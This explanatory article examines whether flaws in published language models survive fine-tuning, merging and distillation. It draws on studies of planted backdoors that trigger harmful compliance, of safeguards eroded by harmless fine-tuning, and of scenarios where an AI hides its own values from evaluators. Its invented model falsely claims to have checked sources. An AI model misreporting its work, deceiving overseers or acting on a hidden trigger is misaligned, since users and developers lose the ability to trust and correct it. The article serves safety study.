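# How flaws in a released AI model pass to its fine-tunes, merges and distilled students

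## What does it mean for one AI model to descend from another?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developing a leading one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, so few organisations attempt it. Far more people adapt a model that someone else has published, for instance to draft legal documents or to work in a minority language. The published model is the base model, and the models others make from it are its descendants. A lineage is the record, often incomplete, of which models descend from which.

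People make descendants because a descendant inherits most of the original's abilities with little extra work. It may also inherit the original's unwanted habits, and how likely that is depends a good deal on how its maker produced it.

### Weights, and how training changes them

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of a neural network affects the units after it. Even a fairly small model has billions of weights. Those trained for *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) have 6.9 billion each. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and a short program for combining the numbers has the whole model.

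Training usually starts from random numbers and improves them in small moves called gradient steps. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text and compares its prediction for the next token (a word or word piece) with the token that really follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token: about 2.3 for a probability of 10 per cent, about 0.1 for 90 per cent. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts it accordingly:

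new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss at the old weights)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number. Each step changes billions of weights slightly and stores no rule in any one place, so nobody can remove a behaviour afterwards by deleting a line from the model file.

Developers run this procedure in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their small models on 550 billion tokens, and leading companies run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the gradient steps on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good reply.

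In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of learning from prepared replies. A person or program scores the answers, and the gradient steps make high-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model named R1-Zero this way. The model made sixteen attempts at each question. A correct answer to a mathematics problem earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for format. The adjustment for each attempt depended on how many standard deviations its reward lay from the average of the sixteen. If four attempts are right and all sixteen have the proper format, the average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an adjustment of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

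A chat-trained model is one that has gone through these later stages to become an assistant. Companies often publish it alongside the version that was only pretrained. Some authors use "base model" only for the pretrained version, but others can build on either, and their choice can matter.

### Flaws, capabilities and faults in the file

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition for American school students from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. After training, R1-Zero also tended to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. Its skill in mathematics is a capability, meaning something the model can do, while the language mixing is a disposition, or trait, meaning a stable tendency in how the model behaves. A flaw is a disposition that the developer did not intend or would remove if it could.

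Nobody deliberately trained the model to mix languages. DeepSeek suggests the habit may have arisen because the pretraining data were mostly Chinese and English and the scoring included no reward for keeping to one language. For the next model, R1, the company added such a reward, equal to the share of words in the right language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. The mixing was more a nuisance than a danger, but a more serious flaw, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive users, could arise in much the same way if the scoring failed to penalise it or happened to favour it.

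Researchers who study inheritance often plant a flaw on purpose so that they know exactly what to look for in the descendants. Sometimes the flaw is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue. A planted flaw may be more or less durable than one that developed over a long training run, so the two kinds of evidence should be weighed separately.

A software vulnerability in a model file is different from a flaw in the model's dispositions. Some file formats can store program code alongside the weights and run it when a user loads them, so an attacker can hide malicious code there. An engineer can delete that code or convert the weights to a safer format without changing how the model behaves. Neither step removes a disposition, because it is encoded in the weights.

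Researchers do not always use "flaw" in the narrower sense. Bengio and colleagues write that developers who build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, inherit those models' flaws. Their examples are weakness against adversarial attacks (inputs crafted to make a model misbehave) and an ability to get round monitoring. Neither is quite a disposition, so this only indirectly supports the idea that a tendency to deceive would pass on in the same way.

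### Four ways of making a descendant

The most common way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training the existing weights further on new data, usually far less than was used in pretraining. Even the heaviest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, a deliberate attempt to give the models knowledge they lacked, used about 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the number used in pretraining. This difference in scale is one reason to expect much of the original model to remain. *Deep Ignorance* also cites a 2023 study by Jain and others, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and rarely alters the capabilities themselves. Whether the same holds for dispositions has to be tested separately, since fine-tuning aims to change how a model behaves.

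Many people fine-tune a model with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which means they freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. If W is one of the model's large tables of weights, the adapted model uses W + UV, where U and V are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while U and V with a width of 16 hold about 131,000 in total. The maker can publish the adapter as a small separate file, which the user adds to a copy of the base model. The adapted model therefore still runs with all of the base model's weights, unaltered.

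A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. In the simplest version, each weight of the merge is the average of the corresponding weights in its parents. Averaging requires parents of the same shape, and it generally works only if they share an ancestor, because networks trained from different random starts store similar abilities in different places.

Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. A model with 6.9 billion weights takes up about 13.8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, where each stored number can have only sixteen values. There is no obvious reason why this rounding should remove a model's flaws while keeping its skills.

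In distillation, the maker instead collects outputs from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have produced highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Companies also routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

### Copied weights and imitated outputs

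These four methods can pass on flaws by two routes. In fine-tuning, merging and compression, the descendant contains the ancestor's weights, altered to some degree. A flaw inherited this way is present from the start and stays unless later processing weakens it. In distillation, the student receives only the teacher's text or other output, not its weights, and it acquires a flaw only if training on that output produces one. We can therefore learn little about the second route from evidence about the first.

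Developers who share models on the website Hugging Face can label a model as a finetune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised version of another, according to the site's *Model Cards*. They can list several parents for a merge. The site has no label for a student model distilled from a teacher.

A model can also descend by both routes. DeepSeek trained a set of smaller students on R1's outputs. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), four of them started from Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one started from Meta's Llama 3.1. The Qwen students trained on about 800,000 samples. Each student got its starting weights from one company's model and its style of reasoning from another's. Under Hugging Face's scheme, a Qwen student would count as a fine-tune of Qwen, so anyone who followed only that link would miss its descent from R1.

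Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so even a closed model, one whose weights its owner keeps private, can have students. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the American company Anthropic claimed that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its closed model Claude to train their own systems. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation. Anthropic also argues that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If so, capabilities would pass through outputs more readily than the disposition to refuse dangerous requests, but the company offers no measurement to support this.

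A model can even learn to imitate another without anyone planning it. DeepSeek reports that the web pages on which it pretrained V3-Base, the model from which it built R1, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. V3-Base isn't quite a student of OpenAI's models, because nobody chose them as its teachers. Still, the example makes it hard to be sure that any recent model has learned nothing from the outputs of others.

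### An invented family

The following invented family of models illustrates these relations. A laboratory publishes B, a chat-trained base model. B tends to tell users that it has checked a source or a calculation when it hasn't, a flaw that arose by itself during reinforcement learning. A medical software company fine-tunes B on doctors' letters and publishes the result, F. A hobbyist averages F's weights with those of another developer's fine-tune of B to make a merge, M. A start-up uses 200,000 of F's answers to train a student, S, which starts from the weights of an unrelated model.

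F and M contain B's weights in altered form, but S contains none of them, so it can inherit B's flaws only through F's answers. If the start-up had instead trained S from a copy of B, S and its teacher F would have shared a starting point. This matters for subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that have no meaningful connection to that trait.

### Why release takes repair out of the developer's hands

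Suppose the laboratory discovers B's habit a year later. If it had kept B on its own servers, it could train a corrected version and switch every user over at once. OpenAI similarly returned its hosted model GPT-4o to the previous version in April 2025, after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. People download it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI has no comparable way to take it back.

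Once weights are available for download, "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", according to Bengio and colleagues. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), made the same statement and added that nobody can ensure that all existing copies receive safety updates. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies on private computers still work and their owners can upload them elsewhere. Hugging Face also advises developers to put quantised versions in separate repositories, so correcting the original file there does not change the quantised ones.

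The laboratory can still train and publish a corrected model, B2. Hugging Face lets a developer link the old model's page to the new version, so visitors to that page can find it. This does not change F. To replace F, the medical company would have to repeat its fine-tuning from B2. The laboratory cannot do this for the company because it does not have the doctors' letters. If F is an adapter, the company could try adding the old file to B2, but it would have to test the combination because it fitted the adapter to B's original weights. The hobbyist would need a new F and a new version of the other parent before making a new M. S contains nothing from B that a corrected file could replace, and the start-up that trained S may not know that F came from B.

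## Does a flaw in a released model survive fine-tuning by others?

The medical software company in the invented family trained its model F on doctors' letters because it wanted a model that writes them well. It never set out to change B's habit of claiming to have checked things. Whether F still makes false claims about checking depends on how far training for one purpose shifts a behaviour that has little to do with that purpose. Elementary calculus shows when this side effect should be large, and the results of experiments on real models partly match this prediction.

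### Why a behaviour can stay put while the weights move

Write θ for the whole list of B's weights and δ for the list of changes that fine-tuning makes to them, so that F's weights are θ + δ. Let f be a measure of the flaw. A convenient one is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the model shows the flaw divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a rate of 50 per cent, 2.2 to 90 per cent and −2.2 to 10 per cent. For small changes,

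f(θ + δ) ≈ f(θ) + g · δ

Here g is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast f rises as that weight increases. The dot means multiplying each weight's slope by that weight's change and adding up the results. A big change to a weight with a slope near zero contributes almost nothing, and contributions from different weights can cancel. This first-order approximation treats the slopes as fixed, but in a real network they shift as the weights change.

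Fine-tuning is a series of gradient steps, so we also know roughly what δ looks like. If h is the average slope of the loss on the new data, then T steps at learning rate η give δ ≈ −ηTh, and the flaw changes by about

−ηT (g · h)

The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the weights move. The overlap, g · h, determines how much of that movement affects the flaw. If the flaw makes the new data harder to predict, the overlap is positive and training weakens the flaw. If the overlap is negative, training strengthens the flaw, and if it is close to zero, the flaw barely changes.

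There is some reason to expect small overlaps. Two unrelated lists of n numbers, treated as directions in space, are almost perpendicular when n is large, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, that is about 1 part in 83,000. But a network uses the same weights for many tasks, so the slopes for two behaviours are rarely completely unrelated. Only an experiment can show how large the overlap is in a given case.

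### A model with two weights

Suppose that B had only two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1, and that its log-odds of falsely claiming to have checked something were

6w₁ + 0.2w₂ − 4

This comes to 2.2, so B makes the false claim 90 per cent of the time. The slopes are 6 for w₁ and 0.2 for w₂.

In the first case, the company's letters summarise consultations in which nobody mentions checking anything. Only w₂ affects how well the model predicts these letters, and training lowers it from 1 to 0. The log-odds fall from 2.2 to 2.0, so F makes the false claim 88 per cent of the time, and no user would notice the difference.

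In the second case, many of the letters say that a result is still pending or that the writer has not yet seen the scan. A model inclined to claim that it has checked everything predicts these sentences badly, so training lowers w₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The weights move the same distance as before, but the log-odds fall by 6, to −3.8, and the false claims drop to 2 per cent.

The letters could also strengthen the flaw, even if every statement in them were true. Doctors often write that they have reviewed a patient's results, and usually they have. If such sentences raised w₁ by only 0.1, the log-odds would rise to 2.8 and the rate to 94 per cent.

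Fine-tuning can also weaken a flaw while barely changing how often it appears. A model that shows a flaw 99.9 per cent of the time has log-odds of 6.9. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 2, the rate falls only to 99.3 per cent, and a tester who counts false claims would conclude that nothing had changed.

### Planted backdoors under further training

Backdoors allow a direct test of this account, because researchers can count how often the cue works. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about how many bad examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. In several of its experiments, however, the model was trained further afterwards, which tests whether the backdoor survives.

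In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat-trained model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests whenever a phrase of three Latin-looking words appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary harmless instructions, and after 100,000 examples the phrase had almost stopped working, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The harmless instructions had nothing to do with the phrase, so each training step presumably weakened the backdoor only slightly, but the effect added up over many steps.

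In a separate check, this kind of fine-tuning cut the same model's score on easy school science questions from 95 to 50 per cent after only 1,000 examples, none of them poisoned. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the model's difficulty in answering with a single letter, as the test required. A company that saw its model deteriorate this much would probably have stopped or chosen gentler settings, and the flaw would have been more likely to survive gentler settings.

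Far less training is enough to weaken a flaw when the new data relate directly to it. In one test, a backdoor made GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through the company's service, switch from English to German on cue. The researchers fine-tuned two poisoned versions on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor markedly. With 100 or more, the cue worked less than 30 per cent of the time, although the rate did not reach zero.

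Roughly 100 relevant examples did much of what took 100,000 irrelevant ones in the Llama experiment. The two results come from different models with different backdoors, so the factor of a thousand is only a rough indication, but the difference is in the direction the overlap term predicts. Souly and colleagues caution that OpenAI's service very likely uses a method such as LoRA, so the backdoor probably sat in relatively few weights, which may have made it easier to remove.

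They also tried the same kind of realignment on Pythia-6.9B, an openly published model that had only been pretrained, after resuming its pretraining to plant the German backdoor. Training on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training on 52,000 examples.

More pretraining on clean text did much less. In one set of runs, the researchers planted the backdoor halfway through Pythia's pretraining and then continued for at least 1,700 steps without further poison. At 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, that is about 3.6 billion tokens, more than many people would use for fine-tuning. The backdoor faded slowly. In another run, where it was planted close to the end of pretraining, the success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as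 much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Under the first-order formula with fixed slopes, the log-odds would drop by the same amount at every step, so the formula describes only the beginning of the process.

A flaw's strength at release is a poor guide to how long it will last. Souly and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia, each with poison mixed into its training data in a different way. The cue initially triggered all three backdoors nearly every time, and the backdoors then faded at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers decline to draw a rule from three cases, which seems right.

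The content of later training seems to matter as much as its length. Souly and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhang and others, who put backdoored models through standard chat training. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish on cue appeared to survive, while one that made them comply with harmful requests on cue mostly did not. Chat training normally includes many refusals of harmful requests, so it probably overlapped more with the second backdoor.

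### Dispositions that come from pretraining

A person who downloads a model from a reputable laboratory has more reason to worry about flaws that nobody planted. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, come closer to testing such a flaw. They pretrained a family of models with 6.9 billion weights each, changing only what the training text contained about AI systems. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the system's own values and hide this from evaluators. Tice and colleagues call choices like the second misaligned and report how often each model makes them.

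The baseline model learned from ordinary web text and chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time on the main set of questions, though nobody had deliberately given it this tendency. When the researchers removed most of the text that mentions AI from the training data, the figure fell to 31 per cent, so part of the tendency seems to come from what people write about AI systems. For other models in the family, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems behave badly or well. These documents appeared either throughout pretraining or only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

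Every model then went through the same chat training, starting with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens. The second stage was direct preference optimisation, which used roughly 270,000 pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices when the prompt tells the model that it is an AI.

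| Documents added to ordinary web text | Pretrained-only model | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| AI behaving badly, throughout pretraining | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| AI behaving badly, only at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| AI behaving well, throughout pretraining | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| AI behaving well, only at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 |

The baseline's tendency, which nobody had planted, hardly changed. It fell further, to 35 per cent, when there was no introductory prompt, but most of it still survived a great deal of training meant to produce a well-behaved assistant. Tice and colleagues point out that the safety examples in this training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and hardly at all with the choices in their scenarios. The overlap, in the sense used earlier, was therefore small.

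The good tendency planted in pretraining mostly survived chat training, while most of the bad one disappeared. The model that read about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining was 35 points better than the baseline before chat training and about 29 points better afterwards. The model that read about badly behaved AI at the end of pretraining went from 29 points worse than the baseline to between 6 and 11 points worse, depending on the prompt. The model that read about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up better than the baseline, which the first-order account does not explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to single out and suppress, and they cite other work consistent with this. They trained each model only once because of the cost, so nobody knows how much of this would recur in a second run.

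The original developer usually does the chat training, although anyone who downloads a pretrained-only model can do it too. Tice and colleagues therefore added a test closer to the medical company's situation. They trained the finished chat models further on 728 million tokens of harmless material, made up of 1.86 million conversations of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Each model kept roughly the level of misalignment it had at the end of chat training, whether high or low.

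The researchers were looking for what a 2025 study by Ji and others called elasticity, where further training moves a model back towards the tendencies it acquired in pretraining. They found no sign of it. However, the multiple-choice questions in the extra training came from material the models had already seen towards the end of pretraining, so the questions probably produced small gradients. Newly written doctors' letters might have changed the models more.

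In these scenarios, a model picks one of two letters, which amounts to predicting what an AI assistant would do. Models of this size cannot carry out the schemes described. The experiment shows that a stable answer to such questions can survive a lot of unrelated training. A habit that shows up in free conversation, like B's false claims, might be more or less durable.

### Losing safeguards by accident

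Refusing dangerous requests is also a disposition, one that developers want to keep, but it is easily lost. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 open-weight models under several kinds of modification, most of them deliberate attacks. Two were designed to be harmless and involved fine-tuning each model on ordinary or specialised data, as a company might when adapting a model to its own field. One trained all the weights and the other used a LoRA adapter. Both raised the models' compliance with harmful requests, with little loss of capability.

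Hossain and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether each answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning. A version with added protection against tampering scored 0.26, so the protection helped but did not solve the problem. These figures are close to a worst case because, for each model and method, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and reported the most harmful result among those that reduced general ability by no more than 10 per cent. A company that fine-tunes once with sensible settings may well lose less of the model's safety.

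There is little doubt that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, including a 2023 paper by Qi and others with the phrase "Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" in its title. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also report that harmless samples alone can compromise the safety training of chat-trained models, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey that includes its own experiments.

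Whether a trait survives may depend on how much the fine-tuning data overlap with it. Harmless fine-tuning data consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, with hardly any refusals. Each example therefore makes the model a little more likely to comply in general, and some of that may carry over to harmful requests. A trait such as B's false claims may never come up in the new data, so fine-tuning may not weaken it. A descendant could then keep flaws that the original developer missed while losing good dispositions that the developer added.

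The experiments support the first half of this asymmetry better than the second. Besides general ability, Hossain and colleagues measured only how far the models complied with harmful requests, so their results don't show whether other unwanted traits remained. Tice and colleagues found an unwanted tendency that persisted through harmless training, but a good tendency planted in their models persisted just as well. In the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmless training removed a bad habit. Settling the question would require fine-tuning one released model with a known flaw on harmless data, and measuring both the flaw and the refusals before and after.

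Fine-tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for a shift in either direction, towards too much compliance or too much refusal. Souly and colleagues saw more refusals in the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described above. On a set of questions that look harmful but aren't, the original model refused 6 per cent, and the version trained on 1,000 examples without poison refused 29 per cent. The medical company might end up with a model that complies too readily or one that won't discuss an overdose with a nurse, so it would have to test for both.

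### When the flaw arose, and how the descendant was trained

The loss of refusals and the persistence of pretraining tendencies suggest that when a behavior is trained in affects whether it survives fine-tuning. Developers usually add refusals late, with little data compared with pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, often fewer. By contrast, when O'Brien's team kept text about biological threats out of pretraining, their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training meant to teach the missing knowledge. That result concerns knowledge, though, and it is easier to see why a model would struggle to learn facts left out of its pretraining than why it would keep a tendency.

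The results on dispositions are less clear. In Tice and colleagues' model family, documents about well-behaved AI had almost as lasting an effect when they were added only at the very end of pretraining as when they were spread throughout (14 against 12 per cent misaligned choices after chat training), although the late dose was less than a tenth of the size. So a flaw does not need to be present from the start to persist. It may matter more that the flaw arrived in pretraining, as running text about how AI systems behave, than that it arrived early. If so, later training would weaken B's false claims, which arose during reinforcement learning, somewhat more easily than a tendency B had picked up from the web. None of these experiments directly tests a flaw that arose during reinforcement learning.

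Two descendants that train on the same data in a different order may not end up with the same flaws. Souly and colleagues found that 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not when they came after 10,000 harmless examples. They could not explain the difference, but guessed that the harmless training had adjusted the weights in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn.

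The amount of training is easier to reason about, but it depends on the learning rate as well as the number of examples. The learning rate multiplies every step, as the formula shows, so a high rate with little data can move a model as far as a low rate with much more. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues needed 90 poisoned examples to plant a reliable backdoor at the lowest learning rate they tried, and only 20 at a rate sixteen times higher. Removing a flaw should depend on the rate in much the same way. If a developer publishes a fine-tune and states only the size of the dataset, others would also need the learning rate to estimate how much of the base model remains.

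A LoRA adapter does not necessarily preserve more of the base model's flaws than full fine-tuning does. It can change each table of weights only in a limited number of ways, but training chooses those ways to suit the new data, and a few well-chosen changes can have a large effect. In the Pythia experiment, adapters were part of the training that removed the German habit. Hossain and colleagues found that adapters and full fine-tuning could both weaken refusals.

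Tice and colleagues fitted adapters of width 32 to four of their models, using data sets of subtly harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. All four models became broadly misaligned, giving extreme answers to questions unrelated to the subject of the training data. One of them had read about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining and had scored far better than the others before the adapters were added. Even for that model, a small adapter trained on narrowly flawed data was enough to override a broad disposition.

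If F is an adapter that happens to suppress B's false claims, the suppression lasts only while the adapter is attached. Anyone who removes or replaces the adapter is using B with its flaw intact.

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and it is uncertain whether larger models behave the same way. Souly and colleagues summarise earlier work in which planted behaviours survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Tice and colleagues cite evidence from Ji and others that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data. If larger models also hold on to unplanted flaws more strongly, the leading open-weight models may pass their flaws to fine-tunes more reliably than small ones do, since they are many times larger than any model whose weights these researchers trained themselves.

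## What happens to a flaw when models are merged?

The hobbyist in the invented family made M without any training, by averaging the weights of F, the medical company's model, with those of G, another developer's fine-tune of B. Whether M still claims to have checked things depends mostly on whether both F and G do so or only one of them. Simple arithmetic predicts a large difference between the two cases, and experiments support much of that prediction, though the arithmetic is an approximation and in places a poor one.

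### Task vectors

A parent's task vector is the list of differences between its weights and those of the base it started from, so F's task vector is F − B. A merge is the base plus a weighted sum of its parents' task vectors:

merge = base + s₁ × (parent 1 − base) + s₂ × (parent 2 − base) + …

The multipliers s₁, s₂ and so on are usually called weights, but "shares" avoids confusion with the weights inside the model. With two parents and shares of ½ each, the formula gives the average of the parents' weights. For example, if a weight is 1.00 in B, 1.04 in F and 0.98 in G, its entries in the task vectors are +0.04 and −0.02, and its value in M is 1.00 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 1.01.

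The models' shares in a merge need not add up to one. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues added several task vectors to a base model, scaling them all by one multiplier tuned on held-out data. Their merged image classifiers kept on average 98.9 per cent of the specialised models' accuracy with two task vectors and 91.2 per cent with eight. The vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which the researchers suspect is why they interfered so little.

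Dispositions can behave the same way. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI language model, on highly toxic online comments, which raised the proportion of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 57 per cent. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, toxic outputs fell to 0.8 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text almost as well as before. Adding a random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8 per cent. The original model's toxicity came from its pretraining, so a direction learned from a deliberately added flaw also reduced one that nobody had planted.

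### Why the parents need a common ancestor

The formula assumes that all parents share a base. When they don't, averaging their weights can weaken an ability that they all have. For example, a tiny network might have two internal units, each of which multiplies the input by one weight and then by another, and output the sum of the two results. In network P, the first unit has weights 1 and 4 and the second has 0 and 0, so the output is four times the input. Network Q has the same units in the opposite order and behaves identically. The average of P and Q has weights 0.5 and 2 in both units, so its output is only twice the input.

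Two models fine-tuned from one base mostly keep its arrangement of units, so the units in one still correspond to those in the other. Ilharco and colleagues merged only models with the same starting weights, though they mention early work on relaxing this condition. They found that a high learning rate during fine-tuning hurt merged models more than their parents. This may be because a high learning rate moves the parents further from the base, so their units correspond less well.

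Good merges come from parent models with the same base, so all the parents have usually inherited that base's flaws.

### A flaw in the base and a flaw in one parent

Section 2 measured a flaw by its log-odds and approximated the effect of a small change in the weights by a sum. Applied to a merge, the same approximation gives

log-odds in the merge ≈ log-odds in the base + s₁ × (change in parent 1) + s₂ × (change in parent 2) + …

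Suppose that B makes false claims about checking 90 per cent of the time, a log-odds of 2.2, and that neither F's training nor G's changed that rate. Both changes are then zero, so M also makes false claims 90 per cent of the time. The shares do not matter, because every mixture of the two parents contains all of B.

Suppose that B rarely makes false claims, with log-odds of −4 (1.8 per cent), and that only G learned to make them often in its own fine-tuning. If G's log-odds are 3 (95 per cent), its training added 7. If M is an average of two parents, it gets half of that increase, so its log-odds are −0.5 (38 per cent). With ten parents, M's log-odds are −3.3, and it makes false claims about twice as often as B. The table gives the predicted rates, in per cent, for plain averages in which the other parents are like B.

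| Where the flaw lies | Flawed parent alone | One of two parents | One of four | One of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the shared base | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| In one parent, log-odds 3 | 95 | 38 | 10 | 4 |
| In one parent, log-odds 6.9 | 99.9 | 81 | 22 | 5 |

The parents in the last two rows both show the flaw nearly all the time, so a tester would find them hard to tell apart. But when each is merged with one other model, the first parent's merge shows the flaw about a third of the time and the second's shows it most of the time. A parent's failure rate therefore predicts the merge's rate badly when the parent's rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

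Averaging also dilutes improvements. In an earlier example, letters about pending results lowered F's log-odds of making a false claim from 2.2 to −3.8, which brought its false claims down to 2 per cent. If the hobbyist averages that F with a G that still has B's habit, the log-odds come to −0.8 and M makes false claims 31 per cent of the time.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula treats a model's behaviour as a linear function of its weights. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers some support for this inside the network, where the features of a model with two added task vectors are roughly the sum of the features of two models with one vector each. But the output depends on those features in a more complicated way, and the approximation is more accurate for some models than others.

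Overconfidence is a good flaw to test because chat training tends to produce it without anyone planting it. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured it with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's stated probability of being right and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. They then mixed pretrained-only models with their chat-trained versions, raising the chat-trained model's share by 0.1 at each step. The pretrained model is the base here, and the chat-trained model is the single parent.

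In Google's Gemma-3-12B, overconfidence grew almost in proportion to the chat-trained model's share of the merge. On a set of very hard science questions, the error was 0.05 in the pretrained model, 0.27 at a share of one half and 0.60 in the chat-trained model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 as the share went from zero to 0.9, then reached 0.32 in the full chat-trained model. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lay between the two on another set of questions. Llama's abrupt jump should be replicated before anyone relies on it, but if it holds, mixing in a little of the pretrained model can remove most of a flaw in one model family and only about a fifth of it in another.

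Merging also weakened good dispositions. As Hu and colleagues increased the pretrained model's share of the mixture, toxicity rose towards the pretrained model's level, though no mixture was less safe than the pretrained model. In Llama, the ability to follow precise instructions fell from 73 to 39 per cent when the chat-trained model's share dropped from 1 to 0.9. A developer who dilutes an unwanted habit this way may lose much of the benefit of chat training.

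Shares above one give worse results still, so merges that fall between two models are a poor guide to what happens far beyond either. When Hu and colleagues added Gemma-3-12B's chat-training vector to the pretrained model at twice its normal strength, the score on the hardest mathematics problems fell from 56 per cent to below 1 per cent, and the model became more overconfident.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) found, in models that handle both images and text, that adding several task vectors works when each one changes the model's behaviour only on inputs from its own task. The paper calls this weight disentanglement. A vector for recognising traffic signs may come close to that ideal, but a model's tendency to flatter users or claim to have run checks it hasn't could show up on almost any input, so vectors that carry such tendencies are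 more likely to interfere with each other.

### Refusals in merged models

Experiments on merged language models have mostly measured whether the models refuse harmful requests. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of unaltered published models as a control. Each pair consisted of a chat model and another instruction-tuned model from the same family. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

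| Model family | First parent | Second parent | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

The merges were about as safe as their parents. The Llama 3 merge was slightly less safe than either parent, which the formula does not allow for, but the difference was only a handful of answers. In all three families the common ancestor was a pretrained-only model with little tendency to refuse, so the refusals came from the parents' task vectors. Both parents had learned to refuse through similar changes, so adding half of each change gave roughly the full change.

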